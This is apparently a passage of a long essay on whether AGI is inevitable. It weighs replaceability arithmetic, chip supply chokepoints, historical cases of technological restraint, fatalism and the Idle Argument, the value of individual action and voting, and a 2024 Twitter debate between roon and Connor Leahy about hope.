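1. If one laboratory or researcher stops, another will do the same work.
2. AGI will then arrive at about the same time anyway.

Therefore stopping achieves nothing.

How true this is depends on how long the replacement takes. Suppose that five companies work independently, and that each would take ten years on average if it were alone, with the same chance of success in every year. The first success then comes after two years on average. If one company stops, the other four take two and a half. In general, when one of *n* companies leaves and each would take *M* years alone, the average delay is

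*M* ÷ (*n* − 1) − *M* ÷ *n* = *M* ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)]

With these figures, the delay is six months. It would be shorter if staff, chips and customers moved from the company that stopped to its rivals, and longer if the rivals had been copying that company, as Chinese developers copy American ones. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were too short to show which effect is larger.

A six-month delay could be well worthwhile. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and safety research removes a tenth of that each year, six months of research would lower the risk by about half a percentage point, more than the 0.36 points needed to break even on the simplest calculation. But if the most careful company was the one that stopped, its departure could raise the risk.

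The same formula applies to joining the race. If two companies are competing and somebody founds a third because they believe AGI is coming anyway, the expected wait falls from five years to three years and four months. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, which presents itself as the more safety-minded company. Whether or not that was wise, a company that joins because it considers AGI inevitable can't also say that joining has no effect on the timing.

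The argument is nearly right about individual researchers' effect on timing. If 5,000 equally skilled people would take five years to reach AGI, one of them quitting would delay it by about nine hours, or by less than an hour if her replacement were 90% as good.

The replaceability argument fails when people apply it to all the companies at once. Each of the five companies can truthfully say that the other four would carry on without it. That does not mean anyone would carry on if all five stopped, because few organisations have the chips, money and staff to replace them.

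Executives often add that if their company stopped, a less responsible one would build AGI instead. If so, the result of building AGI depends on who builds it, and a company that makes this argument can't also hold that the outcome is fixed.

### Chips, data centres, money and people

Frontier AI depends on equipment that very few companies can make. The Dutch company ASML makes all the commercial machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make most of the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the high-speed memory these chips need. A few governments could therefore cut off most of the supply of new chips without any AI company's agreement.

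In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and raw computation. But if powerful AI depends mostly on computation, whoever controls the chips can prevent most of its development. A simple recipe is much easier to suppress when the main ingredient comes from a handful of factories than when anyone can buy the ingredients.

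The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100 chips. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen chips would need about 20 years to do the same training, and about 2,000 years to train a model that took a hundred times as much computation.

Better algorithms weaken this protection. If they cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, then after three years the sixteen chips could train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 in about nine months. The larger model would still take more than 70 years. So controlling chips alone could prevent frontier training for some years, but not forever.

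Controls on new chips also do nothing about existing ones, and they give other countries a reason to make their own. Clifford, a British technology investor, warns in his newsletter that permanent American export bans force China to develop its own chip industry, so America's advantage won't last. Chinese engineers have built a prototype of the kind of chipmaking machine that only ASML sells, though at the end of 2025 it had not made a working chip. If they succeed, a halt would need China's cooperation even more than it does now.

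The other ingredients are scarce to different degrees. The largest data centres are slow to build and hard to hide. Skilled staff are hard to replace quickly, but they can move abroad. Money may be the least dependable, because investors pay for data centres in the hope of much larger profits later. In the 1970s and the late 1980s, funders lost patience with AI and progress slowed without any ban. AI companies now earn substantial revenue from customers, so a third such "AI winter" would probably be milder.

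A few governments therefore have the physical means to stop frontier AI. Whether they would ever agree to stop it, and keep to the agreement, is a political question, and the history of other technologies gives some evidence.

### The record of restraint

Maas and Grace have both collected cases in which people held back from a technology that looked valuable. Maas reports that states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons, which were designed to spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Grace's more domestic examples include American regulators' ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

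These lists are long, but researchers have checked few of the entries. Maas has about 160 candidates and says that many need much more analysis. AI Impacts, where Grace works, has stricter criteria. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three investigated cases: nuclear power, the deliberate infection of vaccine volunteers, and geoengineering (artificially cooling the planet). It lists weapons and human genetic engineering, two often-cited examples, as "plausible cases" that AI Impacts has not investigated.

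Geoengineering shows that a taboo can hold back a potentially valuable technology but can also weaken quickly. According to AI Impacts, geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, but climate scientists and campaigners effectively prevented research into it. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold. Even so, no country has deployed it on a large scale.

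#### Biological weapons

In 1969 President Nixon ended America's programme to develop biological weapons. A treaty that opened for signature in 1972 bans developing, making or stockpiling them, and more than 180 countries have joined. America gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons and its generals found germs slow and unpredictable. It also had a selfish reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

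The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments did not learn the full scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspectors who might have found it earlier.

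The ban still achieved something, since most countries have no biological weapons programme and a government that wants one has to hide it. But a similar record would be a disaster for a ban on superintelligence, because one of the two countries that mattered most cheated for more than fifteen years.

#### Cloning and editing human beings

Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many people expected a human clone to follow, but thirty years later there is no confirmed case. Many countries forbid human reproductive cloning, although the United States has no federal law against it. Cloning often fails and can produce unhealthy animals, and infertile couples have better options. Few people wanted a human clone badly enough to risk a career for one, so this is weak evidence that the world can hold back a technology that people strongly want.

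Editing the genes of embryos is a better test, because it might one day prevent disease or make people more intelligent. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued it, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Nobody has confirmed the birth of an edited child outside his experiment.

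His case is evidence against the idea that China will always do whatever America refuses to do. But an edited baby takes twenty years to become a productive adult, whereas an AI company can sell a better model within weeks. The restraint may also be temporary, since several American start-ups began working towards editing embryos in 2025.

#### The atomic bomb

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear chain reactions, so that German scientists could not use it. A team in Paris refused and published its results. American scientists began to withhold such papers in 1940, but by then governments were interested, and Szilard had helped warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb.

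Fear of a German bomb was a large part of why America built its own. But Clifford notes that Germany had abandoned its programme as early as 1942, so there was never really a race. The Americans carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. About 70 others signed a petition that July against using the bomb on Japan without first offering it public terms of surrender. In August the United States destroyed two Japanese cities. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its own bomb four years later.

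Restraint failed with the atomic bomb because the gain looked enormous, the work was secret, and the bomb was almost finished by the time scientists objected. It also failed because American leaders overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb, so the case gives little support to the view that real competition made the bomb inevitable in 1945. If they had known in 1942 how far Germany was from a bomb, they might still have built one, but perhaps years later, after the war had ended.

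#### How closely AI resembles them

| Technology | Gain to whoever goes ahead | Damage that one violator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | small for a country with nuclear weapons | possibly a pandemic |
| Cloned or edited babies | slow and uncertain | mainly to the children |
| Atomic bomb | enormous in wartime | whole cities, and pressure on other countries to copy it |
| AGI | enormous, with profits along the way | possibly the death of everyone |

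AGI looks most like the atomic bomb, the case in which restraint failed, and partial restraint may help less with AGI than it did with the bomb. After 1945, governments could still limit how many countries had the bomb, and they did so fairly well. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, stopping most countries from building one would not be enough. AI Impacts draws a similar contrast with nuclear power, where preventing half the plants removes roughly half the risk.

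But the table assumes that AGI would benefit whoever built it. Grace argues that if superintelligence would probably destroy its makers too, no one has a deep economic incentive to build it, and they would do so only by mistake. Beliefs about the danger therefore matter as much as the danger itself, because a company that thinks its system is safe will still want to build it.

Maas lists several conditions that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own: a long and uncertain path to the finished product with nothing profitable to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Writing in 2022, he thought these were weak or absent in AI. Companies now clearly have AI products to sell, and several companies share control of the technology. But public aversion has become much stronger, at least in the countries where pollsters have asked, and in that respect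 restraint is more likely than it was when Maas wrote.

The historical record may make restraint look either rarer or more common than it was. Maas warns that people remember dangerous weapons and forget the ones nobody built, so they underestimate how often restraint succeeds. But he and Grace were looking for restraint, and it is easy to mistake a failed technology for a forbidden one. Maas says that electric cars lost out in the early 1900s partly because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation.

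Researchers can disagree about whether a cancelled project is an example of restraint. Maas includes the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American attempt to build thinking machines that the Pentagon's research agency cancelled in the early 1990s, among technologies that people deliberately abandoned. AI Now Institute describes the same programme as a billion-dollar failure. If it failed, cancelling it took little restraint. The record of abandoned technologies still disproves the claim that humanity builds everything valuable that it can, but it can't give a percentage chance that governments would stop AGI.

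### Whom the claim serves

Several critics think people call AGI inevitable because they benefit from saying so. AI Now Institute writes that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" to discussions of AI, which encourages investors to keep funding chips and data centres and gives governments an excuse not to regulate the systems already in use. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, argues that people start by guessing that AGI may exist one day, then treat it as a fixed fact to which every policy must adjust, forgetting that whether to build AGI is itself a matter for policy.

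James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities in Ireland, argues that AGI is being made to seem inevitable. His December 2025 essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". When technology executives say that nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean that nobody can stop them. He adds that the prediction helps to bring AGI about, because investors put in money when they think AGI is near, researchers go where the funding is, and governments hold off regulating for fear of handicapping their own companies.

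Governments use the same language. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, cites an earlier study which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Oldenburg and Papyshev go too far when they say that people who warn of extinction also treat the technology's path as fixed. One of their examples, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for governments to halt the work, so it must think a halt is possible.

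Industry leaders would have a motive to call AGI inevitable whether or not it was. That is a good reason to give their word little weight, but it is no reason to think they are wrong. The rivalry between America and China, for example, would exist even if no company profited from citing it. The critics have interests too. AlgorithmWatch and AI Now Institute work mainly on present harms, and would like governments to pay more attention to those and less to AGI.

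Amodei's record is a better reason to doubt him than his motives are. In January 2026 he called substantial slowing untenable, but in September he asked the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of rival companies endorsed slower development within days. His January claim had looked like a fact about technology, but it was at least partly a guess about what other people would agree to. He still thinks stopping is infeasible.

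O'Sullivan doesn't show how much AI investment depends on talk of inevitability and how much on revenue from existing customers. If he is even partly right, though, the date of AGI's arrival is not inevitable, because AGI will arrive sooner if people expect it and later if they stop. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes two historians who make a similar point, that even if technology does not drive history, it matters that influential people believe it does.

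## Fatalism and what a person or a public can change

A few governments may be able to stop AGI, but most people have no direct control over a government. A nurse who hears that the US and Chinese governments could cut off the supply of chips can reply that she controls neither, so for her AGI might as well be inevitable. She may be a fatalist, or she may only be pointing out how little power she has.

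Fatalism is the view that the outcome will be the same whatever one does, so trying to change it is pointless. *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) defines determinism as the thesis that earlier conditions and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens. A determinist can still think effort worthwhile, because effort is one of the causes. A pessimist expects a bad outcome but may try to make it less likely, as a patient who expects to die may still take her medicine. A voter who thinks her own vote will almost certainly change nothing is not a fatalist either, because she believes that votes decide elections.

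Philosophers usually use "fatalism" more narrowly, to mean the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Fatalism*). *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (Blog of the APA, 2019) complains that people who refute the claim that human action has no influence on the future are attacking something not in dispute. In *Fatalism* (1998), Craig calls that claim barely coherent and suspects that it merely expresses resignation. But people who say that AGI will come whatever we do are making this kind of claim, so it needs an answer.

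One argument for fatalism starts from the claim that it is either true or false today that AGI will exist by 2040. If it is true, it may seem that nobody can prevent it. Aristotle discussed the same puzzle about a future sea battle, and on one reading he concluded that such predictions are not yet true or false. A simpler reply is that a prediction can be true because of what people will later choose to do. If John shaved this morning, yesterday's prediction that he would shave was true, but he could have chosen not to shave, and the prediction would then have been false. Cicero, in *On Fate*, points out that someone who says a true future event cannot become a false one is only explaining what the words mean.

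### The Idle Argument

Ancient philosophers had a name for the reasoning that leads from fate to doing nothing. They called it the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. In Cicero's version, it runs:

1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
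3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.

Therefore there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus, a Greek Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected this argument. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. Socrates' death on a certain day might be a simple fact, fixed whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, it is absurd to say he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Likewise, if the athlete Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent. In these complex cases, fate includes the means as well as the result. You may be fated to recover because you call the doctor, so the first premise is false.

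The same argument about AGI would be:

1. If AGI is going to arrive, it will arrive whether or not governments restrict it.
2. If AGI is not going to arrive, it will not arrive whether or not governments restrict it.
3. Either it is going to arrive or it is not.

Therefore there is no point in restricting it.

Unlike an eclipse, AGI needs people to design it, fund it and supply it with electricity. Whether it arrives in 2035 or never may therefore depend on whether governments restrict it. And if AGI will come whatever anyone does, the engineers at Mechanize, the company that compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, don't need to work on it. They might answer that their work brings it sooner, but then restrictions could delay it.

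Chrysippus's reply also applies to the results of AGI. Suppose it is already settled that AGI will not kill anyone. That may be partly because researchers will spend the next ten years making it safe, in which case their work is not pointless.

His reply leaves a problem. Keith Seddon, a scholar of Stoicism quoted in Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will*, objects that if fate also settled that you would call the doctor, it is unclear how you exercised free will in calling. Carneades, a later Greek philosopher, argued that if earlier causes fix everything, nothing is in our power. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one later version of the Idle Argument as a good objection to the Stoics. These are serious difficulties for anyone who wants both fate and freedom. But patients who call doctors still recover more often, so the difficulties give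 a patient no reason to avoid calling one, and they give a legislator no reason to ignore AI.

### From "I cannot" to "we cannot"

Most people who feel powerless over AI have probably never thought about fate. Their reasoning is closer to this:

1. I cannot change whether or how AGI arrives.
2. Neither can any other individual.

Therefore we cannot change it.

A group can have agency, the capacity to change an outcome by choosing to act, even when none of its members has it individually. For example, twenty villagers can lift a fallen tree off the road though none of them could do it alone. Concluding that a group is powerless because each member is powerless is a dangerous mistake, because people who make it can bring about the result they regret. As *What Is the Point of Helping?* explains, if each person sees no reason to act differently because her act makes no difference, everyone carries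 on and the bad outcome follows.

The premises do not prove that a group can succeed, either. Twenty villagers who never meet will not move the tree. Millions of people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast cannot act as a group until they organise through parties, unions, campaigns and elections. Justice Everywhere's *Massively shared obligations making a difference together* notes that organisations make it easier to see what a group is doing and what part each person could play.

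Even someone who accepts that the group can succeed may ask why she should take part. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) discusses an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will carry it to the men. If everyone gives, the men's thirst is relieved. But a single pint, shared among them, gives each man only about one more drop, and he would not feel the difference.

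Some philosophers answer that you should give your water to express solidarity or to belong to the group that helps. Nefsky thinks such reasons cannot be enough. You could show solidarity by holding up a supportive banner and still keep your water. She also imagines a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change, and two starving hikers who need as many bars as possible. One passer-by has $5, another has $10 and a third has a quarter. The first two can buy three bars between them, and adding the quarter would not buy a fourth. The third person would be taking part if he put it in, but he has no good reason to. If he had a dollar instead, he would bring the total to $16, enough for a fourth bar.

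Nefsky therefore wants an explanation of how one contribution can help. She suggests that an act can contribute to an outcome even if it does not make the difference alone. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, agree that contributions must be able to help, but think the strength of a person's reason to contribute should be proportional to the expected benefit. This view works better for politics, because people have to choose between many good causes and a law either passes or fails. A campaigner is like a passer-by who cannot see how much money is already in the machine, and whose coin will probably buy nothing but might buy the next bar.

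### One vote among a million

Voting is the case that philosophers have studied most closely. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, imagines an election in which a million other people vote and the candidate who is behind has at least a 10% chance of winning. He argues as follows:

1. Most upsets are narrow, so if the leader fails to win a majority, there is at least a 50% chance that she comes within ten points of her opponent.
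2. There is then at least a 5% chance that she gets between 45% and 50% of the vote.
3. That range contains about 50,000 possible totals, and an exact tie is at least as likely as any of the others.
4. The chance of a tie, which your vote would break, is therefore at least 5% ÷ 50,000, or one in a million.

In a reasonably competitive election, the chance that one vote is decisive is at least about one divided by the number of voters. A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to be decisive, but the result also affects more people, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Barnett concludes that voting is worthwhile for a public-spirited person if the better candidate would benefit the average citizen by more than twice the burden of voting on that person. The factor of two arises because he assumes a coin toss settles ties, so breaking a tie raises the better candidate's chance of winning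 only from 50% to 100%.

Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, doubt the third step. Suppose that polls give a candidate 52%, but the pollsters may have missed a group of voters. She will probably get about 52% if they haven't and about 48% if they have, so a tie is less likely than a clear defeat. One explanation for the polling errors before Donald Trump's victory in 2016 is that the samples contained too few white voters without college degrees. Their objection means that a voter cannot infer the chance of a tie from the size of the electorate, though that chance is not zero.

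### An expected 83 lives

The same kind of calculation can be applied to AI. Suppose that joining a campaign gives one person a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive, which means that the campaign succeeds if she joins and fails if she doesn't. Suppose also that success would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8.3 billion people alive, her expected contribution is

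(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 0.01 × 8,300,000,000 = 83 lives

She will almost certainly save nobody. But on the usual way of weighing risks, her action is worth as much as one that would certainly save 83 people, and that would be worth a lot of trouble.

The calculation leaves out the deaths a delay could cause. If the campaign worked by delaying AGI for a year, and AGI would otherwise have prevented all 60 million deaths in the world that year, a one-in-a-million chance of causing the delay would lose an expected 60 lives, leaving a net gain of 23. If the delay lowered the risk of extinction by only half a point, she would save an expected 41.5 lives and lose 60, so she would do better not to campaign.

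#### The probability may be invented

Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million chance. It would be right if the number of members the campaign needed were equally likely to be any number from one to a million, and fewer than a million had already joined. If the number could be anything up to a billion, her expected contribution would fall from 83 lives to 0.083. It would be zero if the campaign were bound to fail or certain to succeed without her.

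Even for elections, a small change in the assumptions can enormously change the estimated value of one vote. Barnett discusses an example by the philosopher Jason Brennan in which a candidate's victory is worth $33 billion and each of about 122 million voters independently has a 50.5% chance of supporting her. One more vote for her is worth about $5 divided by a 1 followed by 2,650 zeros. If each voter's chance is exactly 50%, the vote is worth more than a million dollars. Researchers can at least check such models against the margins in real elections, but there is no record of superintelligence treaties that narrowly passed or failed.

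The figure of 83 lives shows that a tiny chance can matter, but it is a poor guide to whether someone should spend her evenings on AI policy or another cause.

#### The action may backfire

The calculation also assumes that the campaign's success would lower the risk of extinction. Suppose instead that success is 60% likely to lower the risk by one percentage point and 40% likely to raise it by the same amount, perhaps because careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. The expected benefit then falls from 83 lives to 83 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 17. If success is equally likely to lower or raise the risk, the expected benefit is zero, and if it is more likely to raise the risk, she does more harm than good on average. Liron and Enoch note the same problem for voters who are unsure which candidate is better.

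This objection is stronger for AI than for most elections, because well-informed people who all fear extinction disagree about whether a pause would help. It gives her a reason to study the question before joining, and to prefer measures useful under several policies, such as better ways to inspect data centres.

#### Tiny chances could justify almost anything

If the future could hold a million times as many people as are alive today, a one-in-a-trillion chance of being decisive would save an expected 8,000 lives or so. Teaching notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) observe that when an outcome is extreme enough, even a minuscule probability of it has to govern your decisions. They cite Bostrom's story "Pascal's Mugging", in which an unarmed robber gets a man's wallet by promising him an enormous reward. Opponents of a pause can also multiply small chances by large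 numbers, so both sides can use this method to justify almost any sacrifice.

Some philosophers would ignore possibilities that are improbable enough, a strategy that Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls "discounting". Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, asked whether a nuclear engineer would be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Most of us believe she would not. He later added, in a passage that Barnett quotes, that a reactor has many components, and that if engineers ignored a one-in-a-million daily risk from each, there would fairly soon be a catastrophe.

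Parfit's example suggests a way to tell the campaigner from the robber's victim. The campaigner's chance is tiny because she is one of many people whose efforts together might have a good chance of success. But if a million people handed over their wallets, the robber would be no more likely to keep his promise. This test does not settle every case, and the campaigner must still show that the campaign as a whole has a realistic chance. But it explains why someone can take small contributions seriously without obeying everyone who promises or threatens something enormous.

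### When a belief makes itself true

A campaign's chance of success depends partly on what people think that chance is. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers. A hundred would refuse to work on a dangerous project whatever their colleagues did. Another 400 would refuse if they expected at least 300 people to refuse, because they don't want to lose their jobs for nothing. The other 500 would never refuse.

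Expectations determine whether only the first hundred engineers refuse or 500 do. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it, even though the engineers want the same things in both cases. Someone who persuades them that resistance is hopeless can therefore make it hopeless, and then cite the result as proof.

There is some evidence that real people behave like this. Nye and colleagues cite research suggesting that when people don't vote or change their lifestyles, it is mostly because improvement seems politically impossible and they cannot see how their efforts would fit into a meaningful response. Expectations can also give people a reason to act. Liron and Enoch describe a minority whose members seldom vote until polls suggest that their candidate has a real chance. James O'Sullivan argues that belief in AGI's inevitability can also attract investment and discourage regulation.

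Public commitments can break the pattern by giving people evidence of what others will do. Each of the 400 engineers could promise to refuse on the condition that 300 others sign the same promise, so that nobody would risk refusing alone. A treaty that takes effect only once both America and China have ratified it protects governments in a similar way.

But belief alone cannot make an impossible policy possible. If everyone at the company expected 900 refusals, there would still be only 500, because the other 500 engineers would not change their minds. If 400 engineers were enough to finish the project, it would go ahead however many refusals people expected. Confidence in a treaty would not help inspectors find a hidden data centre, and a government with too much confidence might inspect less carefully.

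### An employee, a legislator, a voter and an outsider

Some people can change much more than others. Suppose that passing a bill in the US House of Representatives would have a 1% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Ignoring the costs of delay, passing it would save 830,000 lives in expectation. If every possible split among the other 434 members were equally likely, one member's vote would have a 1 in 435 chance of being decisive, so it would be worth about 1,900 expected lives. The real chance would often be much lower, because parties tend to vote together, but a member can also write amendments, question executives and persuade colleagues.

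A voter in a competitive district where 300,000 people vote might have a one-in-300,000 chance of breaking a tie. If one candidate would vote for the bill and the other against it, her vote is worth about 0.003 expected lives on Barnett's formula, which halves the value of breaking a tie. That is one life for every 300 or so such votes, which is far less than 83 lives per vote but still a lot for an hour's trip to the polling station. Her vote is worth much less in a safe district, and nothing if both candidates take the same position on AI. She can also lobby, organise unions and get out the vote in tight elections, as Nye and colleagues recommend. They think people should spend less time arguing with hostile strangers on social media.

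An employee who simply resigns from an AI company hardly slows it down. She may have the most influence through what she knows. If she learns that her employer has hidden a dangerous test result, she can tell a regulator without needing thousands of colleagues to do the same. She can also join others in refusing particular work. But her salary and shares give her a motive to believe the work is safe, and she may face penalties under confidentiality agreements if she speaks.

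Someone who lives under a dictatorship, far from any AI company, may have almost no influence over AI development. If she says that she cannot change what happens, she is probably right, and it would be unfair to call her a fatalist. She would be wrong only if she concluded that a legislator cannot change it either. She may also gain some influence if she finds an organisation that can use her skills, money or testimony.

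### When to leave it to others

It is often reasonable to leave AI policy to other people. A doctor may do more good by treating patients than by attending meetings about computing power. Someone caring for a sick parent may have no time for it. A person who has read the arguments and still cannot tell whether a pause would help has little reason to campaign for one, though she might support research into the question. Nye and colleagues insist that we compare the expected benefits of different causes, and AI will not come first for everyone who does so.

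A person's reason to help also depends on whether others are already doing the work. A campaign with plenty of volunteers may gain nothing from one more, while another may lack an accountant or translator it needs. Someone with rare knowledge or authority has less excuse to stay out, because fewer people can take her place. For example, a legislator on the committee that oversees AI cannot reasonably leave the subject to the voters who elected her to deal with it.

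A person can leave AI to others without believing that nothing can be done. A doctor who stays with her patients is relying on other people to deal with AI, so she has no reason to tell them that their efforts are pointless.

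## Whether hope is a prison

Someone who could help to change what happens with AGI may still be told that she would be happier, or more useful, if she stopped hoping to. "Hope is a prison" has no known author as a remark about AGI, but several people have argued for something close to it. They disagree about what the prison is:

- Hoping to stop AGI traps people in anxiety that does no good.
- Hoping that other people, or AGI itself, will save us keeps us passive.
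- People should act because it is their duty, whether or not they expect to succeed.

An opponent of AGI who accepts the claim about anxiety may give up her opposition, but if she accepts the claim about passivity, she ought to work harder. If she acts from duty, she could do either, or even take a job building AGI, depending on what she thinks her duty is.

### What hope is

To hope for something is to want it and to believe it is possible but not certain. Hope is different from optimism, the belief that things will probably go well. A patient with a 5% chance of recovery can hope to recover without being optimistic.

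On this definition, people cannot hope for what they believe is impossible. Those who accept the inevitability claim may wish that AGI would never arrive, but they cannot hope to prevent it, so they don't need advice against hoping. The advice is only useful to people who think AGI might still be stopped or changed, and they need a reason other than impossibility to give up hope.

The definition doesn't mention feelings or actions. In the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, which philosophers often use as an example, two prisoners want to be free and know they probably never will be. Red calls hope dangerous because it can drive a man insane, while Andy spends years secretly digging a tunnel. Whether hope harms a person seems to depend on what they do with it.

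### Roon and Connor Leahy

The best-documented argument about giving up hope of influencing AGI took place on Twitter in February and March 2024. Most of it survives because Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) copied it into his newsletter post *read the roon*.

It began when a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts online as roon, wrote that pretty much nothing had to change for AGI to arrive, and that worrying about its timing was "idle anxiety, outside your control". He said people should worry instead about whether their parents hated them or their wives loved them. He added that AGI would still happen if he, half his colleagues and Sam Altman dropped dead, and that if he felt no control, nobody else should.

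PauseAI replied that AGI needs many highly paid engineers and an unrestricted supply of very complex hardware. A user called Simeon claimed that fewer than 200 people at the forefront were irreplaceable, and that any one of them could change the date of AGI's arrival. That is hard to believe, since one researcher quitting usually delays the work very little. Tolga Bilge had a better answer. He largely agreed with roon about OpenAI, because a less responsible company would take its place if it stopped, and concluded that governments had to step in. Even if roon was right that OpenAI could lose half its staff and still finish, a law could stop those who remained.

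Roon complained that his critics had misunderstood him. He said he had only meant that it is better to be anxious about things you can control. He wrote that people could watch "the dance of the gods" but should not fret about the outcome, and that political culture wrongly taught them that general anxiety was a civic duty.

Connor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture and campaigns for limits on AI, had at first thanked roon for his honesty and said that people now had to do something about it. He now answered that the gods have power only because they trick people into doing their bidding. He argued that submitting is easier than admitting that we have agency. He told a story, which he asked readers to treat as fictional, about AI researchers who became depressed because they thought their company's work would doom them. They drove into the desert and took a lot of LSD instead of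 resigning, protesting or petitioning the government. They came back feeling less stressed, without having to confront their chief executive.

Roon's reply was much more moderate than his first post. He wrote that Leahy was obviously not powerless and should do what he could for his cause. But he thought that most people have no idea whether AGI will cause ruin, and that spending all their time worrying about it does them no good. His own rule was to find your duty and do it "without fretting about the outcome". He said he had contacted OpenAI's leaders whenever a planned release worried him, and each time he had been wrong to worry.

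Leahy was not satisfied. He wrote that he wanted the world to be good, rather than to feel good about it. He also thought that a morality of duty could justify anything, depending on the duty chosen. Roon admitted that Leahy "kinda cooked my ass". But another reader, Christian Keil, noticed that Leahy had explained why roon's view would be harmful if it were wrong without showing that it was wrong. Leahy agreed, and said he had criticized roon's way of thinking because he could not refute roon's beliefs about AI in one post.

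Thezvi agrees with roon that people should not waste time worrying about things they do not affect, but rejects the message that nobody can affect AGI. The advice about worry is sound for most people most of the time. Roon's own conduct is evidence against the claim about AGI, since he would hardly have taken his concerns to OpenAI's leaders if he had thought that nothing they did mattered. A few false alarms also do not prove that the next one will be false. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training because of security problems.

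### Anxiety that does no good

The argument about anxiety can be put like this:

1. People who hope to stop AGI, or to change how it turns out, keep worrying about it.
2. For most of them, the worry changes nothing.
3. Worry that changes nothing makes their lives worse.

Therefore they should give up the hope.

The ancient text closest to the slogan is the Roman philosopher Seneca's fifth letter to Lucilius. Seneca quotes another Stoic, Hecato, who promised that if you stop hoping, you will stop fearing. He compares hope and fear to a prisoner and the guard chained to him, who have to walk together. He says both feelings belong to a mind unsettled by looking ahead. He writes that wild animals run from the dangers they see and relax once they have escaped, while people torment themselves over the future.

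This is good psychology, but the animals' method would work poorly for AGI. Fleeing a danger on sight works if the animal can outrun it, but it would be too late to start training inspectors once a superintelligence was out of control. Seneca calls foresight a great blessing that people misuse, so he gives no reason to stop planning.

Nietzsche was harsher. In *Human, All Too Human* (1878), he retells the myth of Pandora, whose box released every evil except hope, which stayed inside when she shut the lid. He says people mistake hope for a treasure, and he calls it the worst of the evils because it persuades them to go on living and so prolongs their torment. That follows only if what lies ahead really is torment. This may be true for a campaigner who has been miserable for ten years and achieved nothing, but it isn't true for a woman who likes her life and doesn't want AI to end it.

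*not the end of all value*, a post on LessWrong, describes a different way in which hope can confine people. Some people who work on AI alignment believe that a future in which alignment fails has no value, so they ignore those futures and work only toward ones in which it might succeed. As success seems less likely, they can bear to think about less of the future.

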